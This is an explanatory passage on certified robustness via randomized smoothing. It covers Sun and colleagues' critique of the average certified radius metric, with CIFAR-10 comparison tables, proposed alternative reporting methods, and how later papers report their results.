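The next table compares the result with Gaussian training and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR on CIFAR-10. The last four columns give certified accuracy in percent at each radius, where radius 0 corresponds to clean accuracy.

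| σ | Training | ACR | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Gaussian | 0.486 | 81.3 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3 | 58.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Easy images | 0.564 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
| | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3 | 50.5 | 38.5 | 27.1 |
| | Easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |
| 1.0 | Gaussian | 0.534 | 51.5 | 36.5 | 23.8 | 13.1 |
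| | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2 | 37.2 | 31.0 | 24.9 |
| | Easy images | 0.844 | 42.0 | 36.5 | 31.1 | 25.6 |

Training on easy images gives the highest ACR at each noise level, but its lead is clear only at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.25, its average ACR over three runs is 0.561, slightly below that of CAT-RS. On ImageNet, a version without the second change achieved between 85% and 97% of the best earlier methods' ACR gain over Gaussian training.

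With σ = 0.5, the easy-image network's accuracy at radius 0 is 9.4 percentage points lower than the Gaussian network's, although its ACR is 35% higher. All the earlier methods in the comparison also lose accuracy at radius 0. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that has a high ACR but never learns to recognise certain people. Certified networks tend to fail on the same hard images, as described in earlier sections, so the same people could go unrecognised whichever method a developer chose.

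ACR is even more misleading as a way to choose σ. In the easy-image networks, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 increases ACR from 0.564 to 0.844 but reduces the share of images classified correctly from 76.6% to 42.0%.

However, discarding hard images does not cause most of the accuracy loss at the smaller noise levels. When Sun and colleagues made only that change at σ = 0.25, accuracy at radius 0 was 81.2%, practically the same as with Gaussian training, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 rose from 50.0% to 53.7%. Using only the attack on the noise lowered accuracy at radius 0 to 76.7%. Discarding images greatly reduced accuracy at radius 0 only at σ = 1.0, from 51.5% to 46.8%. A higher ACR can therefore reflect a real improvement with almost no loss elsewhere, but ACR alone doesn't show when it does.

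### Curves and distributions instead of an average

A curve of certified accuracy against radius separates these cases. The constant ten-class classifier appears as a flat line at 10% that drops to zero at 3.8σ, and using a larger number of noisy copies makes the line longer but no higher. Gains on easy images raise the curve at large radii, and losses on hard images lower it at small radii. Unlike certified accuracy at a single radius, the curve also shows how far beyond that radius the images remain safe.

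Many certified accuracy curves cross, so comparing whole curves does not always rank the methods. Zhai and colleagues introduced ACR for this reason. Hypervolume has the same appeal and weakness for Pareto fronts. Certified accuracy at a single radius also gives a ranking, but the choice of radius can be just as arbitrary. At a radius of 2 in the two-class example, the constant classifier has 50% certified accuracy, and the classifier that is right on every image has 0%.

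Sun and colleagues propose two replacements. When all methods use the same number of copies and the same α, they suggest reporting each method's best certified accuracy at each radius over all values of σ. This is close to the practice in deterministic certified training.

By this measure, their easy-image training beats every other method they tested at all ten radii they list from 0.25 to 2.5. Its leads at radii up to 0.75 are small enough to be chance, but at 1.5 it scores 29.0% against 27.1% for CAT-RS. The neglect of hard images shows only at radius 0, where it scores 76.6% against 81.3% for Gaussian training. Sun and colleagues accept that the field has made real progress at large radii. Their results suggest that much of what raised ACR was useful to anyone who needs large radii, and that the harm was mainly that ACR hid the accuracy lost at radius 0.

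For cases where the number of copies varies, they suggest publishing the distribution of p over the test images, measured with about 100,000 copies. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for fewer copies without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1.0 with 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a p of about 0.81. For the easy-image network, the expected certified accuracy is then 31.6%, the share of test images that reach that level, compared with 36.5% under the standard procedure.

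Under this proposal, one network is better than another only if it has a larger share of images above p for every p from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs therefore stay unranked, as with Pareto dominance. At σ = 0.5, the easy-image network has the highest ACR of the seven methods but does worst for p below 0.75, which corresponds to radii below about 0.34.

### How papers report results now

Sun and colleagues presented their critique at ICML in 2025, and papers since then have varied in which metrics they report. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) still claims state-of-the-art results in both ACR and certified accuracy. *RRISE* also reports an average radius beside certified accuracy, while *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certified accuracy at a series of radii.

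*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) chooses σ for each method using the area under the certified accuracy curve, then reports results radius by radius. In classification that area equals ACR, so the paper still tunes on an average but lets readers see the trade-off. The choice of σ can still favour large radii. The paper also abbreviates "absolute certified accuracy" as ACR, so a reader comparing tables by column headings could confuse the two.

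Sun, Mao and Vechev, who wrote the critique with one other researcher, followed its advice in a later paper, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which reports certified accuracy at each radius and omits ACR. The paper proposes a method that chooses σ separately for each image. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy is higher than that of Multiscale, an earlier method of this kind, at radius 0.5 (45.27% vs. 39.15%) but lower at radius 0 (70.53% vs. 76.51%). On ImageNet, it is higher at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 but lower at 2.0 (17.0% vs. 25.2%).

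In its abstract, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports gains at three radii for each dataset and says that its method is better "across most radii" on CIFAR-10. Without a single score, authors have to choose which radii to put in the abstract, and they can choose the ones where their method does best. Readers can check that choice against the full tables, which they couldn't do with a table of ACRs.
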